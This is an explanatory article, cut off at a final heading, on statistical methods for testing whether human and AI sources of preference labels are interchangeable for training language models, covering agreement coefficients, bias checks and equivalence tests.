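# Statistical tests for whether two sources of preference labels are interchangeable

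## What it means for two label sources to be interchangeable

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller prefers. Developers train language models on such labels when a program can't check the answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer or which of two poems is better. The labeller may be a crowd worker, a physician, a member of a particular national or demographic group, or another language model. A label source is whatever produces the labels, such as an annotator pool (a group of people whom a developer recruits and instructs in the same way), an expert panel, or an AI labeller (a language model with a fixed prompt that asks for preferences or scores).

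Developers often replace one source of preference labels with another, usually people with an AI labeller. Whether the replacement is harmless depends on what has to stay the same. Two sources can favour the same responses overall but differ in how divided their labels are, and that difference can change the trained model.

### How labels train a model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out the procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that later work adopted. A language model generates several responses to each prompt, and labellers pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any response a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the first model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Labellers in the 2019 paper chose among four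 responses at a time, but nearly everyone now uses response pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses.

People disagree about these comparisons, even when they try to apply the same standard. On the four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. So it makes sense to treat a label as a random draw. A source's choice probability on a pair is the chance that a label drawn from that source favours the first response.

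The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, ties choice probabilities to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists what ends up in that single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface on which the annotator worked.

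Training the policy on the reward alone would push it into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective is therefore the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem,

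π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π is the best policy and π_ref the starting model. Solving for r expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, that expression gives a loss which trains the policy on the labels directly, with no separate reward model:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum as RLHF, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two coincide only under certain conditions.

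### Why developers replace one source with another

The most obvious reason to replace human labels with AI labels is price. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 to more than $10 and an AI label less than one cent. Human data is also slow to collect. In the typical contract he describes, worth about $500,000, the buyer discards much of the first batches while the instructions are still being revised.

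The best-known early substitution of AI labels for human ones is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Given a prompt, two responses and a written principle, a language model picks the response that fits the principle better. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the reward model learned from AI labels for harmlessness but still used human labels for helpfulness. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open recipe that goes further by sampling four responses to each prompt, having the model gpt-oss-120b score them, and keeping pairs with large score differences for DPO.

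Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, says that AI feedback eventually became the default, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He repeats a rule of thumb that may explain both: human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. AI judges also differ from one another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four and found that one lacked the length bias of the other three. It warns that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences.

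### Four senses of interchangeability

Two label sources might be interchangeable in any of these senses:

- Equal majorities. On each response pair, most labels from either source would favour the same response.
- Equal choice probabilities. On each pair, the sources favour the first response with the same probability, so a pair that splits one source 60 to 40 also splits the other 60 to 40.
- Equal disagreement patterns. The sources also match in which labels go together. If the people who prefer the longer answer on one pair tend to prefer it on the next, the same must hold in the other source.
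- Equal trained behaviour. The same training recipe, run on labels from either source, yields policies with the same distribution of responses. Because training is itself random, the comparison is between the spread of policies that repeated runs would produce.

Published claims of equivalence can rest on patterns of agreement between annotators. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. They call people and models "observationally equivalent" because recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and because the models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students. This is good evidence that the same texts are hard for people and models, but it does not establish that both have the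 same choice probabilities on each text. The researchers also did not train a model on the labels.

A labeller can match the human majority more easily than it can match human choice probabilities. In a study of paired arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed 56% of the time, while an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. We can infer little about the judge's choice probabilities from this gap. Suppose 70% of people favour one side of every pair. Two people drawn at random then agree 58% of the time. A labeller that always returns the popular answer matches the majority every time, but it chooses that answer 100% of the time, while people choose it 70% of the time. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern in emotion labelling, where models capture the labels but not the uncertainty.

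The choice of target also changes which AI judge looks best. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) had five commercial models rate the toxicity of texts. When they selected a judge the usual way, by its agreement with one aggregated human label per text, it performed 34% worse than the judge they selected with a method that allows for several defensible ratings.

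### Which sense implies which

If two sources have the same disagreement pattern, they also have the same choice probabilities, because the pattern determines how often each response wins on each pair. Sources with the same choice probabilities also have the same majorities, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Suppose two sources have equal choice probabilities on every training pair, and each pair gets one label, drawn independently of the others. The probability of any particular set of labels is the product of the probabilities for the individual pairs, so each possible training set is equally likely under both sources. Training turns a training set and some random numbers into a model, so the trained models also have the same distribution under both sources. This argument does not assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, and it applies to RLHF, DPO and any other method that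 uses only the pairs and their labels.

Two training runs can produce different models even if their label sources are interchangeable. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model.

Independence is the condition that real projects are likely to break, because one person usually labels many pairs. A divided pool, in which half the members always prefer the longer response and half the shorter, has the same choice probabilities as an indifferent pool, in which everyone picks at random. Both are 50% for every pair. If a new person labels each pair, the training data can't distinguish the pools. If one person labels every pair, a model trained on the divided pool's labels will favour either long or short answers, while a model trained on the indifferent pool's labels will favour neither.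 So when there are few annotators, two sources must match in their pattern of disagreement as well as their choice probabilities.

Anonymous labels cannot reveal that pattern. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proved that, for a broad class of estimators, such labels do not allow a consistent estimate of how much reward differences vary between types of people. Data that link two labels to the same person make such an estimate possible. Like the indifferent pool, an AI labeller sampled repeatedly with one prompt could match a divided population's choice probabilities on every pair without containing that population's factions.

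Equal majorities guarantee much less. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average choice probability against the alternatives, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs. The table applies it to invented sources that label three responses, a, b and c, to one prompt.

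| Label source | a over b | a over c | b over c | Average for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pool | 60% | 60% | 95% | 60%, 67.5%, 22.5% |
| AI labeller that always returns the human majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100%, 50%, 0% |
| Panel P | 60% | 70% | 60% | 65%, 50%, 35% |
| Panel Q | 40% | 90% | 40% | 65%, 50%, 35% |

The human pool and the AI labeller have the same majority on all three pairs. Yet the reward model trained on human labels ranks b first, because b beats c so heavily, and the reward model trained on AI labels ranks a first. A developer could remove the difference by polling the entire pool on each pair and training on the winner. A small poll would not be enough, because where the choice probability is 60%, a vote among five people matches the pool's majority only 68% of the time.

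Panels P and Q show that different labels can produce the same trained behaviour. Their majorities are opposite on two of the three pairs, but each response has the same average choice probability in both panels. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the choice probabilities only through those averages, so with enough data the two panels give the same reward model and policy. Two sources that differ in confidence can also lead to the same policy. If one source's rewards are twice as large as the other's, the formula for π shows that doubling β for that source gives the same optimal policy. A very large β also keeps the policy near the starting model whatever the labels are. A finding of equal behaviour therefore applies only to the β and training method used, and a developer who changes either has to check again.

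### Pairs chosen or generated during training

The choice of pairs is also part of the recipe. Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO's ranking of responses can depend on which alternatives the developer samples, even with unlimited data. They estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing how often each alternative appears could alter the ranking for 306 of them. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*'s recipe, the AI judge's scores determine both which pairs enter training and which response wins. Replacing that judge would change the pairs along with the labels, so a comparison on a fixed set of pairs would miss part of the effect.

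The problem grows when the policy generates new pairs as it learns. Ziegler and colleagues used new pairs because a reward model trained on the starting model's responses becomes unreliable once the policy writes differently. They retrained the reward model 19 times on fresh labels during a run. In 71% of comparisons on one summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on the original responses.

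In such a loop, the sources must match in every round. If they match on the initial pairs, the policies after the first round have the same distribution, and so do the pairs they generate. The sources must then match on those new pairs for the policies to have the same distribution after the second round. Labels on an archived data set cannot show whether the sources will keep matching as training changes the pairs. For example, an AI labeller might match people on answers of ordinary length but diverge from them on very long ones, which appear only after training has begun to reward length.

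### The statistical vocabulary

A choice probability has to be estimated, and most preference data sets are poorly suited to this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that repeated labels and annotator information are often missing, and gives preferences between chatbot answers as an example. An AI labeller is easy to ask again, and its answers also vary. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), an AI judge asked four times made the same choice every time on 73% to 79% of prompts. But a labeller with a choice probability of 90% gives four identical answers about 66% of the time, so such a result does little to distinguish a probability of 90% from one of 99%.

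Suppose a researcher collects 100 independent labels on one response pair from people and another 100 from an AI labeller, and 60 of the human labels and 70 of the AI labels favour the first response.

The null hypothesis is the statement being tested, usually that there is no difference. Here, it is that the two choice probabilities are equal. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and in this example it is about 0.14. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would not reject it here. Failing to reject it does not prove that the two probabilities are equal, and 0.14 is not the probability that they are.

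Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a given size exists. If the true choice probabilities were 60% and 70%, a test with 100 labels per source would have a power of about 32%. Raising the power to 80% would take about 360 labels per source.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval for the difference between the two sources runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, which is consistent with either no difference or a large one. To conclude that a difference is too small to matter, a researcher needs an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

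The bootstrap estimates uncertainty when there is no simple formula for it. The researcher draws a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval. If each annotator labelled hundreds of pairs, the researcher should resample whole annotators, because treating single labels as independent will usually make the interval too narrow. When the comparison is between trained models, resampling the test prompts captures only the uncertainty from the prompts. The developer can measure variation between training runs only by training several models on each source. Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of this variation, so they left the error bars off one of their main comparisons.

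## Agreement statistics and what they leave out

Most published comparisons of label sources report how often the labels match. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both sources, but it can be high by chance. If two labellers each independently pick 95% of answers at random to call safe, they will agree on about 90% of answers. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this expected agreement.

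### The main coefficients

Most of them have the same form,

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate p_e. The table gives the versions for two labellers and two labels, as Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, define them. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items to which each labeller gives the first label, and p is the average of the two.

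| Coefficient | Chance agreement p_e | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Each labeller has its own label frequencies |
| Scott's pi | p² + (1 − p)² | Both labellers have the same label frequencies |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | Chance agreement needs at least one labeller to guess |

In AC1, chance agreement is half the rate at which labellers guess, because a random guess between two labels matches the other labeller half the time. Nobody can observe that rate, so Gwet approximated it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of one label. The approximation is 1 when the two labels are equally common and falls towards 0 as one becomes rare.

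Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to more labellers. If n people label item i, and n_ij of them choose category j, the agreement on that item is the share of pairs of people who match:

P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If five people split four to one on an item, their agreement P_i is 12/20, or 0.6. The average of P_i over all items is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squared category shares.

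Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement within items and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across items. Alpha also works with missing labels and with ratings on a scale, where it can give large differences more weight than small ones. For unordered categories with no missing labels, it is almost the same as Fleiss's kappa. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated 81 scenarios in which the true values of the two statistics differed only at the fourth or fifth decimal place. When they deleted half the labels at random in three of those scenarios, Fleiss's kappa was off by more than 20% each time, because it can use only fully labelled items, while alpha was off by less than 1%. This makes alpha the natural choice for crowd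 workers, who seldom all label the same pairs. For confidence intervals, Zapf and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that resamples items with all their labels.

For two labellers and unordered categories, Krippendorff's alpha equals Cohen's kappa, apart from a tiny correction for sample size, only if the labellers use each label at the same rate as each other. Two label sources may well use labels at different rates, so the equivalence described in *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) may not hold for them.

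### When one label is rare

Suppose two labellers each mark 5 of 100 answers as unsafe, but never the same 5. They agree on 90 answers. Cohen's kappa is −0.05, because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. AC1 is 0.89. If both labels were equally common, both coefficients would be 0.80 at the same 90% agreement. Statisticians call a low kappa at high agreement the kappa paradox.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most labels. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but their overall kappa was 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives a milder case from psychiatric diagnosis, where one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, that kappa is "moderate" and that AC1 is "substantial". However,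 the scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

AC1 reflects how rarely the labellers contradict each other on the 100 answers, and kappa reflects the fact that they never both label the same answer unsafe. The second fact matters more to a developer who wants to filter out unsafe answers. The counts for each combination of labels show both.

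For preference labels, the skew depends on how the researcher codes them. The usual coding is left or right, with the order of the two responses randomised, so each label occurs about half the time. If either labeller's choices split evenly, p_e for Cohen's kappa is exactly 0.5 and kappa is 2p_o − 1, which adds no information to percent agreement. RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, always places the correct response first, so kappa against its labels is zero for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order, and their 21 AI judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

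On MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the same judges' percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than their kappa. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85% of the human labels and had a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance, which is how Norman and colleagues explain the gap, can explain less than half of it, since 85% agreement on two balanced labels corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. Most of the rest is probably because their percent agreement left out the pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to have included them.

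### Human agreement as the yardstick

Researchers often compare kappa with a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how much people disagree on a particular task. If 70% of people favour one response in every pair, no labeller can match individual human labels more than 70% of the time.

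Many published agreement figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree on the same pairs. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 matched 73% of human preference labels for summaries, 74% for helpfulness and 56% for harmlessness. We can't tell from these figures alone which is close to the human level. Agreement also depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 405B matched 60% of the harmlessness labels when it chose between responses, and 82% when it scored them.

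Agreement between people on the same items is a better baseline. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts an AI judge as human-like if its average kappa with the human annotators is within one standard deviation of their average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. This range widens as the human annotators become less consistent, so a poor set of annotators makes the test easier to pass. Some of the replacement tests in a later section build on alpha in a similar way.

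An AI labeller's agreement with a majority vote should be compared with a person's agreement with the majority of the other people, so that both figures measure the same thing. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much people agree on them and, within each group, compares the AI judge with a person left out of the panel. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo seemed better than people at judging content. A control using only human ratings showed the same advantage, so the advantage came from how the comparison was set up.

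An AI labeller sometimes agrees with people more than they agree with each other. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people classified 1,150 web documents, and each had a higher average kappa with two language models than with the other people. A labeller that reliably gives the most popular answer would produce this result, and so would careless human annotators. The two sources would not be interchangeable in either case.

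An AI labeller can agree with people exactly as often as they agree with each other and still not be interchangeable with them. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the same response on every pair, so that two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time. An AI labeller always gives the same answer when shown the same pair, and it picks the popular response on 70% of pairs and the unpopular one on the rest. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. But its probability of choosing the popular response is either 0% or 100% on each pair, whereas for people it is 70%. Even the majority of its repeated labels would differ from the human majority on 30% of pairs.

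### Two labellers with the same kappa

Agreement coefficients also leave out the direction of errors. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and labellers A and B each err on 300 pairs. A's errors are random, while B always errs by choosing the longer response when people prefer the shorter one.

| | Both choose longer | People longer, labeller shorter | People shorter, labeller longer | Both choose shorter |
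|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| Labeller B | 500 | 0 | 300 | 200 |

Labellers A and B each agree with people on 700 pairs. The human labels split evenly, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4 for both labellers. But A picks the longer response 50% of the time, while B picks it 80% of the time. A reward model trained on B's labels would probably learn to reward length itself.

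The other coefficients differ between A and B, but in opposite directions. Alpha is lower for B (0.34, against 0.40 for A) because it pools the label frequencies. AC1 is higher for B (0.45, against 0.40 for A) because B's one-sided errors make "longer" the more common label, which lowers AC1's estimate of chance agreement. Choosing the labeller with the higher AC1 would therefore mean choosing the biased one.

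McNemar's test is made for this kind of difference. It uses only the pairs on which the two sources disagree. If b is the number of disagreements in one direction and c the number in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

The null hypothesis is that disagreements are equally likely in both directions, meaning that both sources choose the longer response equally often. A statistic above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05. The statistic is 0 for A, whose disagreements split 150 to 150, and 300 for B, whose disagreements split 300 to 0. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses the same test to check whether changes to a medical prompt affect how often all annotators agree.

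The result depends on how the choices are coded. If the researcher records each choice as left or right, and the order was random, the longer response is on the left in about half of B's 300 errors. The disagreements split about 150 to 150, the statistic is close to 0 for both labellers, and all the coefficients return to about 0.40. The left/right coding can reveal position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split between positions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 12.5 points away. Both models had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so checking whether a judge repeats its answers would not have revealed the bias.

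McNemar's test is also limited in what it detects. Labeller A passes it despite being wrong on 30% of pairs, and a labeller choosing at random would pass too. The researcher has to think of the relevant attribute beforehand, such as length, tone or formatting, and a source can pass on every attribute tested while relying on an untested one.

B is an extreme case. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. For B, it would be 0.6 if every length difference were the same size. But other kinds of one-sided error do occur even when agreement coefficients are respectable. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that an AI judge and a person agreed on 80% of 521 bibliographic fields, with a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two types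 of field. For example, the judge treated a preprint's identifier as an error where the person saw another version of the same paper. Without those two types, kappa was 0.84.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026) is a clearer warning because its AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Two people marking riddle answers as right or wrong had a kappa of 0.80, and individual AI judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with those people. However, the judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so switching judges or taking a vote among several would leave much of the problem. Agreement also varied by community, with a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili and 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

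Reporting how often each source uses each label is a simple precaution. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which studies online attitudes to homelessness, reports the differences between these rates, or prevalence gaps, because a model can agree moderately well with people and still exaggerate how common an attitude is. In the worked example, the gap in how often the longer response is chosen would be 0 points for A and 30 for B.

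### Agreement within and between pools

When each source gives several labels per item, a researcher can compare agreement between the sources with agreement inside each one. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a coefficient for this. Cross-kappa takes one label from each pool:

κ_x = 1 − d_o/d_e.

Here d_o is how often the two labels differ on the same item, and d_e is how often they differ when the items are drawn at random. If each pool gives only one label per item, cross-kappa reduces to Cohen's kappa.

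Cross-kappa is low whenever the task is hard, even if the pools are identical. So Wong and colleagues divide it by the geometric mean of the two internal reliabilities:

normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(κ_X · κ_Y),

where κ_X and κ_Y are the kappas within each pool. A perfect replication gives 1, however much people disagree. The result is close to the correlation between the pools' average labels after removing the effect of noise.

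They tested it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within first city | Kappa within second city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

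Workers in each city agreed fairly well among themselves about contentment, but there was no detectable agreement between the cities. Two pools can therefore be equally reliable and still give unrelated labels. The cross-kappa for awe was also very low, at 0.08, but workers within each city hardly agreed about awe either.

Two sources can have different choice probabilities even when the normalised value is 1. Suppose that people are unanimous on each of the 1,000 pairs and that labeller A has an independent 30% chance of error each time it sees a pair. A's choice probabilities differ from the human ones by 30 percentage points on every pair. Its internal kappa is 0.16 and its cross-kappa with people is 0.4, which gives a normalised value of exactly 1. The low internal kappa reveals the difference, and Wong and colleagues advise comparing the internal reliabilities as well.

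Plain percent agreement, measured in all three ways, is enough to recover the difference in choice probabilities. Let H be the chance that two people agree on a pair, M the chance that two AI labels agree, and C the chance that a person and the AI labeller agree, each averaged over all pairs. If the labels on a pair are independent draws, then

average squared difference in choice probability = (H + M)/2 − C.

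The exact yardstick for AI-human agreement (C) is the average of human-human agreement (H) and AI-AI agreement (M). The earlier AI labeller that met the human yardstick had H = 58%, M = 100% and C = 58%, so the average minus C is 0.21 instead of 0. When people are unanimous, this difference is 0.09 for labeller A, which has an M of 58%, and 0.30 for labeller B, which has an M of 100% if it makes the same 300 errors every time. It separates A from B even with left/right coding, and nobody has to suspect length first. It doesn't identify the cause of B's errors, because a labeller with fixed errors unrelated to length would get the same result. It also requires at least two labels per pair from each source, which most preference data sets lack.

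### People and models on 14 political science tasks

The study by Nakamura and colleagues is among the most thorough to use agreement between people as a benchmark. For each of the 14 studies, they took 100 texts and wrote a codebook with definitions and rules for a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a passage concerns taxes. The models and three doctoral students applied the same codebooks. The students, who were also the paper's authors, skipped the usual practice coding and discussion of hard cases so that they would have no information the models lacked. As they acknowledge, a trained team would probably have agreed more.

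The three coders' alpha ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model except Mistral 7B, the oldest. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and those same models. Some of the low values reflect rare labels. In four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, the coders agreed more than 85% of the time but had an alpha below 0.45.

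The researchers also hired 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study, half of them the texts on which the models agreed most and half the texts on which they agreed least. The crowd workers' average alpha with the three coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. Replacing crowd workers with one of these models would have brought the labels closer to those of the three coders in most of the 14 studies, but the crowd was closer in three.

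People and models tended to disagree on the same texts. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched a held-out coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when those two disagreed. When two coders give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the third, so a coder picked at random from the two always has a 50% chance of matching. The 66% figure therefore does not show that models do better than people on hard texts. Two randomly drawn model labels also differed more often where the coders split (25%) than where they were unanimous (7.5%). Subject experts, who labelled 20 texts from each of two studies, agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed and 60% of the time where the models disagreed.

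For one task, classifying advice to American presidents during international crises, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow. Crowd workers agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that vague instructions caused much of the disagreement, but only for this one task.

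For the stronger models, these figures support both grounds on which Nakamura and colleagues claim observational equivalence. But their criterion is weaker than that phrase suggests. It doesn't specify how close the levels of agreement must be, so an alpha of 0.47 can count as comparable to 0.61. A labeller could also meet it while making one-sided errors like labeller B's, if those errors fell mainly on texts that people disagree about.

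The study also had seven open models classify every text ten times, with random sampling switched on. On texts that divided the coders, four of the seven gave more than one answer on at most 6% of texts. The highest figure was 41%, for gpt-oss-20b. So the panel of 13 models splits where people split, but most of these single models give the same answer nearly every time. A developer normally replaces people with one model and one prompt, which would return near-unanimous labels on texts where people are divided.

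The argument is also harder to apply to preference labels. In a classification task, the codebook is meant to capture a particular concept, so a clearer rule that makes people agree has probably removed a misunderstanding. But two people who prefer different chatbot answers may both understand the instructions and want different things. A rule such as "choose the shorter answer if both are correct" would raise agreement among people, and between people and models, by replacing the annotators' preferences with the developer's.

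## Testing for equivalence instead of failing to find a difference

Claims that an AI labeller agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other seldom state what margin of difference is close enough. Many researchers test for a difference and treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that the sources match. But small studies rarely find a significant difference, so collecting less data makes it easier to claim a match. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the sources differ by at least the chosen margin, and the researcher needs enough data to reject it.

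### The two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from generic drug testing, where a manufacturer has to show that its version delivers as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. In the 1980s, many companies tested for a difference at the 0.05 level. If they found none, and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference that mattered, they declared the drugs equivalent.

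Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the power approach can declare equivalence in an imprecise study but not in a more precise one with the same observed difference. Suppose a difference of 20 units matters and a small study observes a difference of 10. With a standard error of 6 units, the method declares equivalence. With a standard error of 2, it doesn't, because the difference is then statistically significant. The method's risk of wrongly declaring equivalence can also exceed the 5% that many users assumed. It could reach 6% in a study with about 12 subjects, and its maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

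Schuirmann's alternative tests each side of the margin separately. Let d be the observed difference, SE its standard error and δ the margin. The researcher computes

t₁ = (d + δ)/SE and t₂ = (δ − d)/SE,

and concludes that the true difference lies between −δ and δ only if both exceed the critical value, which is 1.645 in large samples at the 5% level. A large t₁ rules out a difference below −δ, and a large t₂ rules out one above δ. Running two tests needs no correction, because both must succeed and the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

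The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. In the drug example, the two one-sided tests reject equivalence at a standard error of 6 and accept it at 2, the opposite of the older method.

Research on AI judges has begun to adopt the procedure. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), annotators rated 250 pairs on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from 3. The researchers did not treat this as evidence of equivalence, so they also ran two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.30, which showed equivalence in every case.

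### An example with three sample sizes

Suppose two people and an AI labeller each label every response pair. For each pair, the researcher scores the AI labeller 1 if it matched the first person and 0 if it didn't, scores the second person the same way, and subtracts the second score from the first. The average of these differences is AI-human agreement minus human-human agreement. Say the two rates are 64% and 66%, a difference of −2 percentage points, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. With two possible labels, these agreement rates imply that the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the standard error is 0.6/√n for n independent pairs.

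| Pairs | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.0 | −7.9 to +3.9 | −6.9 to +2.9 | No | No |
| 1,600 | 1.5 | −4.9 to +0.9 | −4.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| 6,400 | 0.75 | −3.5 to −0.5 | −3.2 to −0.8 | Yes | Yes |

With 400 pairs, the data are consistent with both a 6-point loss and no loss, so the study is inconclusive. A study of this size has almost no chance of showing equivalence because the 90% interval is nearly as wide as the equivalence margin. The interval would fit inside the margin only if the observed difference were within a tenth of a point of zero.

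With 6,400 pairs, the AI labeller agrees with people less often than people agree with each other, but the gap is smaller than the amount the researcher declared to matter. The two results are compatible because one test checks whether the gap is zero and the other checks whether it is smaller than that amount. Under the older drug-testing method, the researcher would have declared equivalence with 1,600 pairs, where the power to detect a 5-point difference is about 91%, and withdrawn that conclusion with 6,400.

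If the true difference is −2 points, a new study of 1,600 pairs would show equivalence only about 64% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 2,500 pairs, or about 1,200 if there were no true difference.

A study can also find a significant difference without settling whether it matters. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared three pairs of settings for measuring a language model's confidence on 198 questions. All three comparisons were inconclusive at the margin chosen in advance, but in one of them the interval for the difference excluded zero. That setting did change the result, but the study was too small to show whether the change was larger than the margin.

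### When non-inferiority is enough

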